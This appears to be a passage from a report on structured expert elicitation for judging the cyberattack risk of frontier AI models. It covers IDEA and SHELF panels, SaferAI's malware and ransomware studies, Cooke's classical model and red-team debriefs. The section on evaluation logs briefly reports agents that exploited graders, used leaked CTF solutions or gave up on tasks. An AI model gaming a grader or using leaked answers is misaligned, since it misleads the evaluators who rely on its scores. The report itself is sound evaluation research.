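1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

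Starting with the extremes makes the expert think of reasons for a low answer and a high one before giving a best guess. The fourth question replaces the common instruction to give a range that has a 90% chance of containing the truth. People given that instruction tend to make the range too narrow. Murray and colleagues chose the four-question format for SaferAI's risk models to reduce this overconfidence.

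The format reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge et al., 2010) tested it on epidemiologists and ecologists. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68% of the time, a considerably smaller gap than in earlier studies.

Since experts choose their own confidence levels, the organizers have to put the ranges on a common scale before comparing them. Hemming and colleagues do this by stretching or shrinking each side of the range around the best guess. For a common level of 90%, the formulas are:

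new lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 90 ÷ stated confidence

new highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 90 ÷ stated confidence

Suppose one expert gives a range of 30% to 60% for initial access, with a best guess of 40% and 60% confidence in the range. Rescaling to 90% confidence increases the distance from the best guess to each limit by half, so the range becomes 25% to 70%. A colleague who gave 35% to 50% with 90% confidence keeps the same range. The first expert's range was twice as wide as the colleague's and is now three times as wide. This rescaling is crude and can push a limit below 0% or above 100%, in which case the organizers set it to 0% or 100%.

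The fourth question makes sense for SaferAI's success probabilities because they can be read as rates over many attacks, and a rate has a true value. It makes less sense for a one-off event, such as whether GPT-6 Astra can exploit at least ten of twenty named products under the agreed conditions. The model either can or cannot, so there is no true probability for an expert's range to contain. For such events, Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth question and ask only for a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability. A panel on Astra could avoid this problem by asking how many of the twenty products the model can exploit, which is a quantity with a true value, and then calculating the probability of reaching ten from the answers.

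### SHELF, which ends in agreement

The statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which starts in much the same way. Each expert privately writes down plausible limits and then a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. The expert usually adds quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. The facilitator fits a probability distribution (a curve showing how likely each value is) to each person's answers and shows the curves to the group, who then discuss them face to face.

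The methods differ in their final step. A SHELF group has to agree on a single distribution. The facilitator asks the experts what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing their individual judgments and listening to the whole discussion. The experts don't have to share the same belief themselves, since that would often be impossible.

Suppose three experts put an attacker's chance of success at 30%, 35% and 60%. An IDEA organizer who used a simple average would report about 42%, regardless of how good their reasons were. A SHELF group might decide that the expert at 60% had a good argument about poorly defended companies but had overlooked backups, and agree on a curve with most of its weight between 25% and 50% and a tail toward higher values. This result takes the arguments into account, but it depends much more on the facilitator's ability to restrain the loudest person,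 because everyone in the room knows who is speaking.

IDEA seems a safer choice than SHELF for judging a frontier model. The panel would probably include outside testers under contract to the developer, or researchers with public positions on AI risk, and requiring them to agree would put pressure on whoever is in the minority. A decision-maker may also need to know that one expert in nine expects a disaster. SHELF's records preserve the individual judgments, but people will quote the agreed curve.

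### Do rounds make the answers better?

Rowe and Wright collected the experimental evidence in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of people who never interacted; they were less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi groups were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. Delphi showed no consistent advantage over other structured group methods.

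These are decent results for a procedure that takes so little effort, but many of the experiments differed greatly from what RAND intended. Researchers often had students answer general-knowledge questions and gave them only numbers as feedback, without reasons. Rowe and Wright thought that a Delphi with real experts and proper feedback might do better than the laboratory versions. That is plausible, but most of the studies did not test the method a cyber panel would use.

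The main evidence for IDEA comes from forecasts of geopolitical events, which the researchers could later check against what happened. In *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol for Structured Expert Judgement* (2016), Anca Hanea and colleagues asked whether discussion does harm by making the experts' errors more alike. They found a modest loss of independence, but gains in group accuracy made up for it. Murray and colleagues cite this work to explain why they held a discussion in the malware pilot.

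The gains in accuracy depend on which experts change their estimates. Suppose five experts estimate a quantity whose true value is 30. Two who know the subject well say 30 and 35, and the others say 50, 60 and 70, so the average is 49. After seeing the group's answers, the first two keep their estimates, and the experts at 60 and 70 move down to 52 and 55. The average falls to about 44, closer to the true value. If the two knowledgeable experts had been less sure and moved up to 45 while the others made the same revisions, the average would have stayed at about 49. The panel would have ended in much closer agreement without being any more accurate. Something similar happened with SaferAI's ransom question, when a simulated expert who had understood it correctly moved toward colleagues who had not.

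Nobody has run a controlled test of rounds on questions about AI and cyberattacks, and it would be difficult. A geopolitical forecast resolves within months, but a question about how often a criminal group would succeed with a hypothetical model may never resolve, because criminal groups don't disclose how often they fail. The case for rounds in this field therefore rests mostly on results from other subjects and on how often cyber experts have misread the questions.

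### The malware pilot of 2025

SaferAI's malware pilot was a compressed version of IDEA. Murray and colleagues invited twenty people who worked on both cybersecurity and AI, and eleven accepted. Two had to withdraw and two left after the first hour of a two-hour online workshop, so seven answered every question. Two of the seven had misread the question, and excluding them left five complete sets of answers.

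The organizers had chosen five Cybench tasks that resembled making malware. They ranked the tasks by first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed in the original competition. The easiest, an analysis of a malicious script, took seven minutes. The hardest, which required getting past a web firewall to run code on a server, took five and a half hours.

The experts had 15 minutes for each task. They spent the first seven and a half minutes reading the description and typing an estimate and a short reason into a shared spreadsheet. They then had five minutes to look at the other estimates and talk, and two and a half minutes to revise their own. The organizers split the experts into two groups, because people in groups larger than five tend not to hear everyone out, and placed colleagues from the same organization in different groups.

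The published individual estimates show that five minutes of discussion greatly narrowed the range on one task and left it almost unchanged on another. On the easiest task, seven people's first estimates ran from 25% to 75%, and their second estimates from 25.5% to 30%. Nearly all of the change came from one person, who went from 75% to 30%. The average fell from 35% to 28%, and the lower figure is much more plausible because current models could already do the task and its baseline was 25%. On the fourth task, which had taken the fastest humans about four hours, the five remaining experts started between 32% and 60% and ended between 33% and 60%. Discussion brought the estimates within each of the two groups closer together but moved the groups further apart.

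The headline results are conditional on how hard a task the model can solve:

| AI available to the criminal group | Estimated chance of making working malware |
|---|---|
| None (baseline, from an earlier study with professional forecasters) | 25% |
| Models of early 2025 | 30–35% |
| A model that saturates Cybench | 40–65% |

On these figures, the models of early 2025 raised the group's chance by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, and a model that had mastered Cybench would raise it by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. Three or four estimates from people who each had a few minutes to think could change the higher range a lot, so it indicates little more than the direction and rough size of the effect.

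### After the benchmark runs out

Cybench scores rose quickly. According to Murray and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% later that year, including nearly all the tasks with first solve times under 21 minutes, half of those between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% of those that took longer. SaferAI's conversion matched the model to a task that had taken humans about 45 minutes, which is close to the pilot's second task. The experts' final average for that task was 36%.

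The models of late 2026 are much stronger. Cybench's hardest puzzles took the fastest human teams between five hours and a day, and a model that can take over the Zero Energy range without help can almost certainly solve most or all of them. The saturation case that the pilot's experts considered as a hypothetical now applies, and by their estimates the group's chance is 40–65% for as long as it has full access to such a model.

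Even so, this range is a poor estimate for today. The experts judged a model at the top of Cybench, which has no harder tasks to measure models well beyond that level. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra would both fall at the end of the curve and get the same estimate, although their results on cyber ranges are very different. For a criminal with unrestricted access to Astra, 40–65% may well be too low. But the experts had the defenses of early 2025 in mind, and companies have also begun to use AI to find and fix their own security flaws. A new panel could use the old range as background, but it would need to base its estimates on a harder test.

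### The ransomware panel

For its second study, SaferAI gave the experts much more time and a much larger task. The organizers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on the small-company ransomware scenario.

Each expert had up to 50 estimates to make, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Each estimate consisted of four numbers, so a full set had 200, along with written reasons. The experts completed two rounds in their own time. Between rounds, they met in an online workshop led by superforecasters, who are skilled at questioning forecasts but had no cyber estimates of their own to defend.

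In the workshop, experts raised considerations that no benchmark covers. When asked how many more ransomware gangs would appear if AI made hacking easier, some said that technical skill was not the main obstacle. Most gangs rent their ransomware from a larger operation, which has to accept them first. LockBit, once the biggest of these operations, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that newcomers could work alone using old ransomware code that anyone can download. The objection was that victims pay criminals whose threats they believe, and an unknown group has no reputation. An expert who had looked only at how hard the benchmark tasks were could easily have missed all of this in the first round.

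In the panel's final estimates, total annual harm rises with each harder task the AI can solve, and it rises more steeply with BountyBench, which uses real software flaws, than with the puzzles in Cybench. For the AI of late 2025, most of the increase in the chance of a successful attack came from privilege escalation, and little came from lateral movement. For an AI that could solve everything in both benchmarks, the increase was spread more evenly across the stages of the attack.

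The increase in total harm was much larger than SaferAI's estimate from simulated experts, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues chart the total with wide error bars and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. A small share of very damaging outcomes pulls the average above the middle half of the outcomes. The sensible reading is that nine experts expected better AI to increase this kind of ransomware damage substantially, but were much less sure by how much.

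### The MIT Delphi

The largest Delphi on AI risk had a very different purpose, which was to rank 24 kinds of risk, from privacy loss to dangerous weapons. Saeri and colleagues, a team based partly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts answered online questionnaires in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. In the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the reasons people had written, without names. The panel did not meet, so the study was closer to RAND's original design than either SaferAI panel was.

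| | Malware pilot | Ransomware panel | MIT Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7 finished, 5 usable | 9 | 272, of whom 214 finished |
| Rounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Exchange between experts | Five-minute discussions | Facilitated online workshop | Written comments only |
| Time | Two hours | About eight weeks | Three months |
| What they estimated | One step of an attack | Ten factors of one attack scenario | Severity of 24 kinds of risk |

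For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carried on as usual, and a 12% chance if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. 27% of the experts named weapons and cyberattacks among the three risks that worried them most, more than named any other risk.

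This might help a government decide where to spend money, but it can't support a verdict on a model. The category includes biological weapons and autonomous drones as well as hacking, and it covers everyone from a state weapons program to one person with an ordinary chatbot. The experts didn't judge a particular model or see any test results. The 21% would not have helped OpenAI decide whether Astra met its threshold, even though the study had about thirty times as many experts as the ransomware panel.

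The probabilities were also imprecise despite the size of the panel. The 95% confidence interval around the 21% estimate ran from 15% to 27.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts were risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasts, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their peers. If most of the panel shares a bias like this, three rounds of feedback cannot correct it.

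### Weeks of work against a release date

SaferAI spent about $10,000 and eight weeks on the ransomware panel. The money is trivial for a company that trains frontier models, but the experts are harder to find. Separate nine-person panels for each of SaferAI's nine scenarios would have required 81 people, and at the same acceptance rate SaferAI would have had to approach almost 400.

Time is the larger problem. OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and released the model 27 days later. An eight-week panel that began on the day of the announcement would have reported on October 2, a month after the release.

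A slow panel's forecasts can also be out of date by the time they are published. Halstead and Righetti ran their survey on computer worms between July 2025 and January 2026. The median expert expected AI to let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2029. Then Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was much better at writing exploits. By the time they published, Halstead and Righetti thought both forecasts looked conservative. They could not rule out that a freely downloadable model of that strength, without safeguards, would already be enough to give that many hackers this ability.

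The pilot gives some idea of the drawbacks of shortening the panel. Experts had seven and a half minutes per task, which left no time to look anything up, and several gave no reasons. They also noticed that working through the tasks from easy to hard nudged their estimates upward. The organizers discovered the two misreadings only after the workshop, when they could only discard the answers.

Longer gaps between rounds give organizers a chance to catch errors while experts can still correct them. In the ransomware study, one expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, as if AI had made the attackers far less effective, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI. Either may have had a good reason. A facilitator who has only five minutes before the workshop probably won't notice such answers, but a few days would leave time to ask the experts about them.

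A panel on a new model could keep both rounds and save time by asking fewer questions. SaferAI needed 50 estimates per expert because it wanted a curve that would also apply to future models. A company deciding whether to release one model needs estimates for only one level of AI ability, which is ten per expert. At the pilot's pace, 50 estimates would take twelve and a half hours and ten would take two and a half. Even if proper reading and discussion made that four times as long, each expert would need about ten hours. That would fit into the 25 days between OpenAI's "cannot rule out" and its "meets", if the company had already recruited the experts, cleared them to see confidential results and tested the questions.

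Organizers could also elicit the full curve months before a model exists and read the answer off it when the test results come in. This removes the panel from the release schedule, which suits a company that expects to release several models a year. However, the curve is useful only while the benchmark behind it still distinguishes between new models, and Cybench had mostly stopped doing so within two years of the pilot.

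## Choosing experts and testing their calibration

A company that wants a panel ready before a model's release has to choose the members early. Hardly anyone has all the knowledge needed, so the panel has to combine several kinds of expert. To judge a model like Astra, it needs people who have broken into well-defended networks and can tell whether an exploit that works in a laboratory would work elsewhere. Zero Energy had no security team, so the panel also needs defenders who know what such a team usually catches. Threat-intelligence analysts track criminal and state hacking groups and know what holds them back in practice, such as a new ransomware gang's lack of a reputation. People who evaluate AI models can tell whether a score reflects ability, a leaked answer or a limit on the number of turns. Forecasters are good at turning the other experts' knowledge into a probability, but most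 have never attacked or defended a network.

Few people combine more than two of these, partly because the careers rarely overlap. Many of the best attackers work for governments and can't discuss what they know, and testing AI models for hacking ability was hardly a profession five years ago. SaferAI invited people who worked on both cybersecurity and AI to its malware pilot, and some of them still found the material hard to judge. On the fourth task, one expert put the criminals' chance of success at 60% and found what the model had done impressive "even if I personally don't understand exactly what's going on at every stage". Another, who admitted they couldn't solve the task in four hours, put the chance at 35%.

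Organizers therefore have to recruit a panel whose members together cover the relevant fields. They could also ask each expert only about their own field, so that threat analysts estimate the number of attackers and penetration testers estimate the chance of breaking in. But on a nine-person panel, that might leave only two answers per question, so one bad estimate would count for half of the result.

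### Employees, contractors and benchmark authors

The people who know most about a new model often have a stake in how its risk is judged. A developer's employees may want to release it, and a testing company under contract may want more work. Security vendors sell protection against the threat they would be estimating. Someone who built a benchmark has a professional interest in believing it measures something important.

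Nine participants in the malware pilot agreed to let Murray and colleagues publish their names and employers. Two worked for Cisco, which sells security products, and one for Pattern Labs, the testing company now called Irregular. Three came from government bodies in the US and Britain, and one was a co-author of the paper. These connections don't show that anyone's estimate was biased, but listing them lets readers take them into account.

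Letting some people with a stake inform the panel without giving estimates is better than excluding them all, which would remove most of the people who have seen the model work. A benchmark's author can check the descriptions of its tasks, as one of Cybench's creators did for the pilot, and leave others to judge what the tasks imply about real attacks. Developer staff can answer questions about training data and test settings, then leave before anyone gives an estimate.

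Contracted testers are the hardest case because few outsiders have comparable experience. The organizers could collect their estimates and publish the panel's average with and without them. If seven independent experts average 47% and two contracted testers average 15%, including the testers lowers the panel's average from 47% to 40%. Readers can then see how much the result depends on trusting the testers.

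### Cooke's classical model

Even an expert with no stake in the verdict may be overconfident, and job titles are a poor guide to who is. An expert is well calibrated if their 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to measure calibration in the 1980s. Risk analysts call it the classical model and have applied it to subjects including nuclear safety, volcanoes and food poisoning. The formulas appear in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix to *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020).

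The organizers mix seed questions in with the questions they need answered. A seed question is one from the expert's field whose answer the organizers know or soon will, but the expert doesn't. For each one, the expert gives three percentiles. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the 5th percentile, a 50% chance of falling below the 50th (the median) and a 95% chance of falling below the 95th. A panel that uses the IDEA format can approximate these percentiles by rescaling each expert's range to 90% confidence and treating the best guess as the median.

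The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert's uncertainty is realistic, the true answers should fall into the bins in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organizers count the actual proportions, s, and calculate the mismatch:

I(s,p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty bin contributes zero. The organizers multiply the mismatch, I(s,p), by 2N, where N is the number of seed questions. If the expert's percentiles are right and the questions are independent, the result approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how large such mismatches get by chance. The calibration score is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the expert's.

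The example below compares two experts who have each answered ten seed questions.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected share | Expert A: answers | Expert A: s ln(s/p) | Expert B: answers | Expert B: s ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.05 | 3 | 0.538 | 1 | 0.069 |
| 5th to 50th | 0.45 | 3 | −0.122 | 4 | −0.047 |
| 50th to 95th | 0.45 | 2 | −0.162 | 5 | 0.053 |
| Above the 95th | 0.05 | 2 | 0.277 | 0 | 0 |
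| Sum, I(s,p) | | | 0.531 | | 0.075 |
| 2N·I(s,p), with N = 10 | | | 10.62 | | 1.50 |
| Calibration score | | | 0.014 | | 0.68 |

In the first row, three of the ten true answers fell below Expert A's 5th percentile, so s is 0.3 and the entry is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) = 0.538. Adding the four entries and multiplying by 20 gives 10.62. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least that large only 1.4% of the time. Half of the true answers fell outside Expert A's 90% ranges, when about one in ten should have. A perfectly calibrated expert would equal or exceed Expert B's mismatch 68% of the time.

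Nobody can get a perfect score of 1 on ten questions, because that would require half an answer in each outer bin. The highest possible score is 0.83, with 1, 4, 4 and 1 answers in the bins.

Most experts do badly on this test. In the studies the appendix covers, from 2006 onward, only 140 of 530 experts scored above 0.05. The best and worst scores on the same panel usually differed by a factor of 10,000 or more.

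### From scores to weights

An expert can get a respectable calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful. If such ranges contain all ten true answers, with five above the expert's medians and five below, the expert scores 0.55. The classical model therefore adds an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's estimates are.

For each question, the organizers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and extend it at both ends, typically by 10%. They spread each expert's probability evenly within each bin and compare the result with a flat distribution over the whole interval. If w₁ to w₄ are the bins' shares of the interval's width, the information score for that question is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/wᵢ) over the four bins. On an interval from 0 to 100, an expert with percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one with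 a range half as wide, at 40, 50 and 60, scores 1.15. An expert's overall information score is the average across the seed questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. Suppose Expert A gave narrow ranges and has an information score of 1.15, while Expert B's is 0.55. Multiplying by their calibration scores gives 0.016 for A and 0.37 for B, so B gets 96% of the weight even though B's information score is about half of A's. Calibration nearly always affects the weights more than information does because calibration scores vary by orders of magnitude within a panel.

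The model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off. The organizers try different cut-offs, score the resulting weighted panel on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the cut-off that gives the panel the highest product. The cut-off is also there so that, in theory, experts who want the highest long-run score do best by reporting what they really believe.

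### The contest with equal weights

The malware pilot gave every expert the same weight, which requires no seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared equal weights with performance weights on 33 professional studies. Performance weights did better in all but one study when they scored the panels on the same seed questions that had set the weights. This test favors performance weights because they were tuned to those questions.

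For a fairer test, they set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, scored the panel on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, a result that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand tries. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

The performance-weighted panels did better overall because their ranges were much narrower. On questions they had not seen, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equally weighted panels. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so the loss in calibration is modest, and in many fields the narrower ranges justify it. This is less clear for a judgment of cyber risk, because the decision may depend on the upper end of the range.

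Robert Clemen of Duke University, the main early critic, asked in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) whether the weights encourage honest reporting on each question and how well they perform on questions not used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and tested the panel on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Other researchers using the same approach found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not after expanding the set to 40.

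Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that removing questions one at a time is unfair to performance weights. Colson and Cooke give the example of a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts deserve the same weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is then removed from the record, the expert who favors heads gets four times the weight of the other. The combined chance of tails falls to 32%, and this forecast is tested on the missing tail. The same thing happens with every toss, so the errors accumulate.

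Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 studies into halves, set the weights on each half, and tested them on the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. The coin example convincingly explains the bias in Clemen's test, but Cooke developed the performance-weighting method and co-wrote both large comparisons that favor it.

Clemen's question about honesty is harder to dismiss, because the classical model rewards experts for getting the right frequencies over a whole set of questions, not for answering each one honestly. Cooke defends this with two imaginary weather forecasters who use the same mix of probabilities over 1,000 days. For the first, it rains on exactly the predicted share of days. For the second, it always rains when the forecast is above 50% and never when it is below. Under a standard score that grades each day separately, the second forecaster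 does better, by 0.835 to 0.665, even though it always rains when that forecaster says 65%. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would also prefer the second. But a panel that has to report a probability of serious harm needs events it rates at 65% to happen about 65% of the time, which favors Cooke's approach.

A practical weakness is that who gets the weight can depend on a few seed questions. One study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using different groups of 13 questions, seven experts each had all the weight with some groups and none with others. In 12 of the 33 earlier studies, the weighted result was the same as the best expert's. A company that commissioned nine opinions might therefore publish only one, and with different seed questions it might have been another expert's.

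Still, chance does not fully explain the differences between experts. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, creating artificial experts who differed only by chance. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than those of 95% of its shuffled versions, compared with the two or three studies expected if the real experts had also differed only by chance.

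### Seed questions for AI and cyberattacks

Hanea and Nane acknowledge in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the classical model is demanding. Much of the work is finding good seed questions, which organizers of a cyber panel could draw from several sources.

| Seed question | Source of the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What share of a new set of software flaws will the model exploit? | A benchmark whose results are still secret | Tests knowledge of benchmarks more than of attacks |
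| In how many of ten runs will the model take over a cyber range? | An institute that delays publishing its result | There are few ranges, and testers on the panel may know the answer |
| How many of this month's serious vulnerabilities will attackers use within 90 days? | Public lists of exploited vulnerabilities, such as the one kept by the US agency CISA | Some attacks go unnoticed, and AI's part in them is unclear |
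| What cybercrime losses will the FBI report for the year? | The FBI's annual report | The wait is long, and the total includes fraud that requires no hacking |

OpenAI's new test set included 20 recent V8 flaws. In August 2026, organizers could have asked experts what share of them Astra would exploit. An expert who had seen only Astra's perfect score on the original ExploitBench might have given 50%, 75% and 95% as the low, middle and high percentiles. The answer was 39%, which falls in the bottom bin because it is below the expert's lowest percentile.

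Ten questions of this kind about one model would make a bad test. The chi-square calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but an expert who underestimated Astra could miss all ten for the same reason. Someone who happened to be optimistic about that model would then receive nearly all the weight. A better set would mix models, developers and years, and include some questions about real attacks that did not involve AI.

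Seed questions also need careful wording and accurate background facts. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) asked 421 people to predict the best Cybench score at the end of 2025. They based the question on the benchmark's original 40 tasks in case its creators later changed them. But they told respondents the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

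Questions about a company's own verdicts are also risky, because the company can change what it rates after the question is asked. The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in four areas, and OpenAI then rewrote its framework and dropped one of the areas, persuasion.

### Forecasting records from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the survey's predictions with the results. The median forecast for Cybench was 62%, but the best score reached 82%. This 20-point miss was the largest among the survey's four benchmarks with percentage scores. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%.

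Some respondents expected companies to hide high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny, and others did not extend the existing trend. The outdated starting point may also explain part of the error. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points over the 35% they had been told about. Adding the same gain to 45% would have given 72% and halved the error.

Respondents did somewhat better on a question closer to an overall judgment of cyber risk. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium during 2025, and it did. But that forecast was only slightly better than guessing 50%, and one question isn't enough to show skill.

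These forecasters were mostly not cyber experts. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. There is even less evidence on cyber specialists' forecasts, but it shows similar errors. AISI wrongly expected Zero Energy to survive 2026, and the forecasts in GovAI's worm study already looked too slow when the study was published. All of these errors were underestimates of AI's hacking ability. If most of a panel shares that tendency, weighting experts by performance helps only when at least one member doesn't share it.

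Replacing the cyber experts with professional forecasters probably wouldn't solve this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 predictions that superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022, and found the two groups about equally accurate. The questions covered climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI, so the result is only indirect evidence about hacking.

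Forecasts of actual damage can't be scored yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts predicted the cybercrime losses that the FBI would report. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion for 2025, and the experts' median forecast for 2026 was $25 billion if AI progresses slowly through 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The FBI's 2026 total will be of limited use for scoring these forecasts, because nobody will know until 2030 which condition applied. An organizer who wanted a seed question would ask for a single unconditional forecast.

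### From benchmark forecasts to real attacks

Experts who forecast test results well would deserve higher weights only if they were also better at judging real attacks. Evidence on this is scarce even in fields that have used the classical model for decades. The questions that panels are convened to answer seldom get a definite answer later, so the large comparisons set weights with some seed questions and tested them on others. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if experts differ because of something specific to the seed questions, the advantage of weighting might not extend to the questions that matter.

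The 2025 survey gives some reason for doubt, because its respondents as a group were fairly accurate on most benchmarks but much less so on real-world outcomes. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Their forecast for the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem was about three times the actual figure. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on such outcomes. Good data on cyberattacks is also limited, since victims often keep quiet and attackers rarely explain how they got in. However, group medians can't show whether the individuals who did best on benchmarks also did best on real-world outcomes.

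Organizers could test this directly by giving each expert ten questions about unreleased test results and ten about which known vulnerabilities attackers will exploit, then checking whether the experts who scored well on one set also scored well on the other. With nine experts, the correlation between the two rankings would have to reach about 0.7 before luck became an unlikely explanation, so a useful test would need several panels. Even a strong correlation would be incomplete evidence, because exploiting a known flaw is only one part of an attack. It also would not resolve conflicts of interest, because an employee can answer a seed question honestly when it has no bearing on the employer's next release.

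Until someone runs such a test, a cautious organizer would publish each expert's seed scores, without names, and report the equal-weight and performance-weight results side by side. Murray and colleagues found that members of the ransomware panel varied greatly in how confident they were about their own uncertainty, and seed scores would at least indicate whose confidence was justified. Collecting these scores need not delay a release. A developer that releases four models a year could keep a standing pool of experts and ask each of them three seed questions before every round of testing, yielding twelve scored answers per expert within a year.

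## Turning red-team debriefs into evidence

A red team is a group of security specialists who test a system by attacking it. After a week with a new model, they usually know things that the scores don't show, such as where the model got stuck and what they told it to get it moving again. A panel that sees only the scores misses this. If a tester just tells the panel about the week, the experts hear observations, guesses and excitement mixed together. A red-team debrief is a structured interview that draws out what testers saw and separates it from what they concluded.

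### What testers know that scores miss

A failed task usually scores zero, whether the model made no progress or was one step from success. OpenAI gave more detail for GPT-5.6 Sol and its sister model Terra, reporting that they could find vulnerabilities and build pieces of exploits but, in testing, could not complete an attack on a hardened target by themselves. A panel can use this detail to identify where the models stalled and which further ability would make their successor more dangerous.

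A success is just as hard to interpret without knowing how much a person helped. OpenAI says that in most AI-assisted vulnerability research, a human directs the model, contributes ideas, points it at code they know well and stops it from following dead ends. A success with all that help is evidence of uplift, but it is much weaker evidence that the model meets OpenAI's Critical conditions, which are about what a model can do without a person.

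Agents fail at some tasks for reasons that have little to do with skill. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 attempts at 71 CTF tasks by agents based on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks. Two used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required one in every turn.

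The test itself can also be at fault. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which models play an airline's customer service agent, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. When they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved on all five tries rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Faults can also inflate scores. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, searched its logs and found agents that had come across leaked solutions or exploited the grader. Kirgis and colleagues list some cases in which agents found the answers to CTF tasks on blogs.

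Logs can answer many of these questions without an interview, but many of AISI's transcripts were as long as a novel, and a tester knows which parts matter. Testers may also have done things the log doesn't record, such as restarting a crashed machine. Only someone who knows the field can judge whether an approach was new, which matters because OpenAI's second Critical condition requires "novel" strategies.

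### A procedure for the debrief

Interviewers can borrow from two established methods. US Army historians interviewed soldiers straight after battles in the Second World War. According to *Enhancing your practice*, an article on debriefing in radiology, the Army drew on those interviews when it developed the after-action review in the 1970s. *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (US Army, 2013) divides the review into four parts: what was supposed to happen, what happened, what went right or wrong, and how to do the task differently next time.

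The critical decision method is an interview about one difficult event. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in a study of fire commanders (*Critical Decision Method*, Gary Klein's website). *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes it as an extension of an older technique for studying critical incidents. Klein and his colleagues added questions about which cues the expert noticed and whether the situation seemed typical.

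After-action reviews and the critical decision method both need some adaptation. An after-action review is meant to improve performance, and there is decent evidence that it does. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* cites a review of 46 studies in which debriefs raised effectiveness by about 25% on average. That result doesn't show that participants remember events accurately. The critical decision method is a way of interviewing people about their own decisions, whereas a tester mostly has to explain what a model did.

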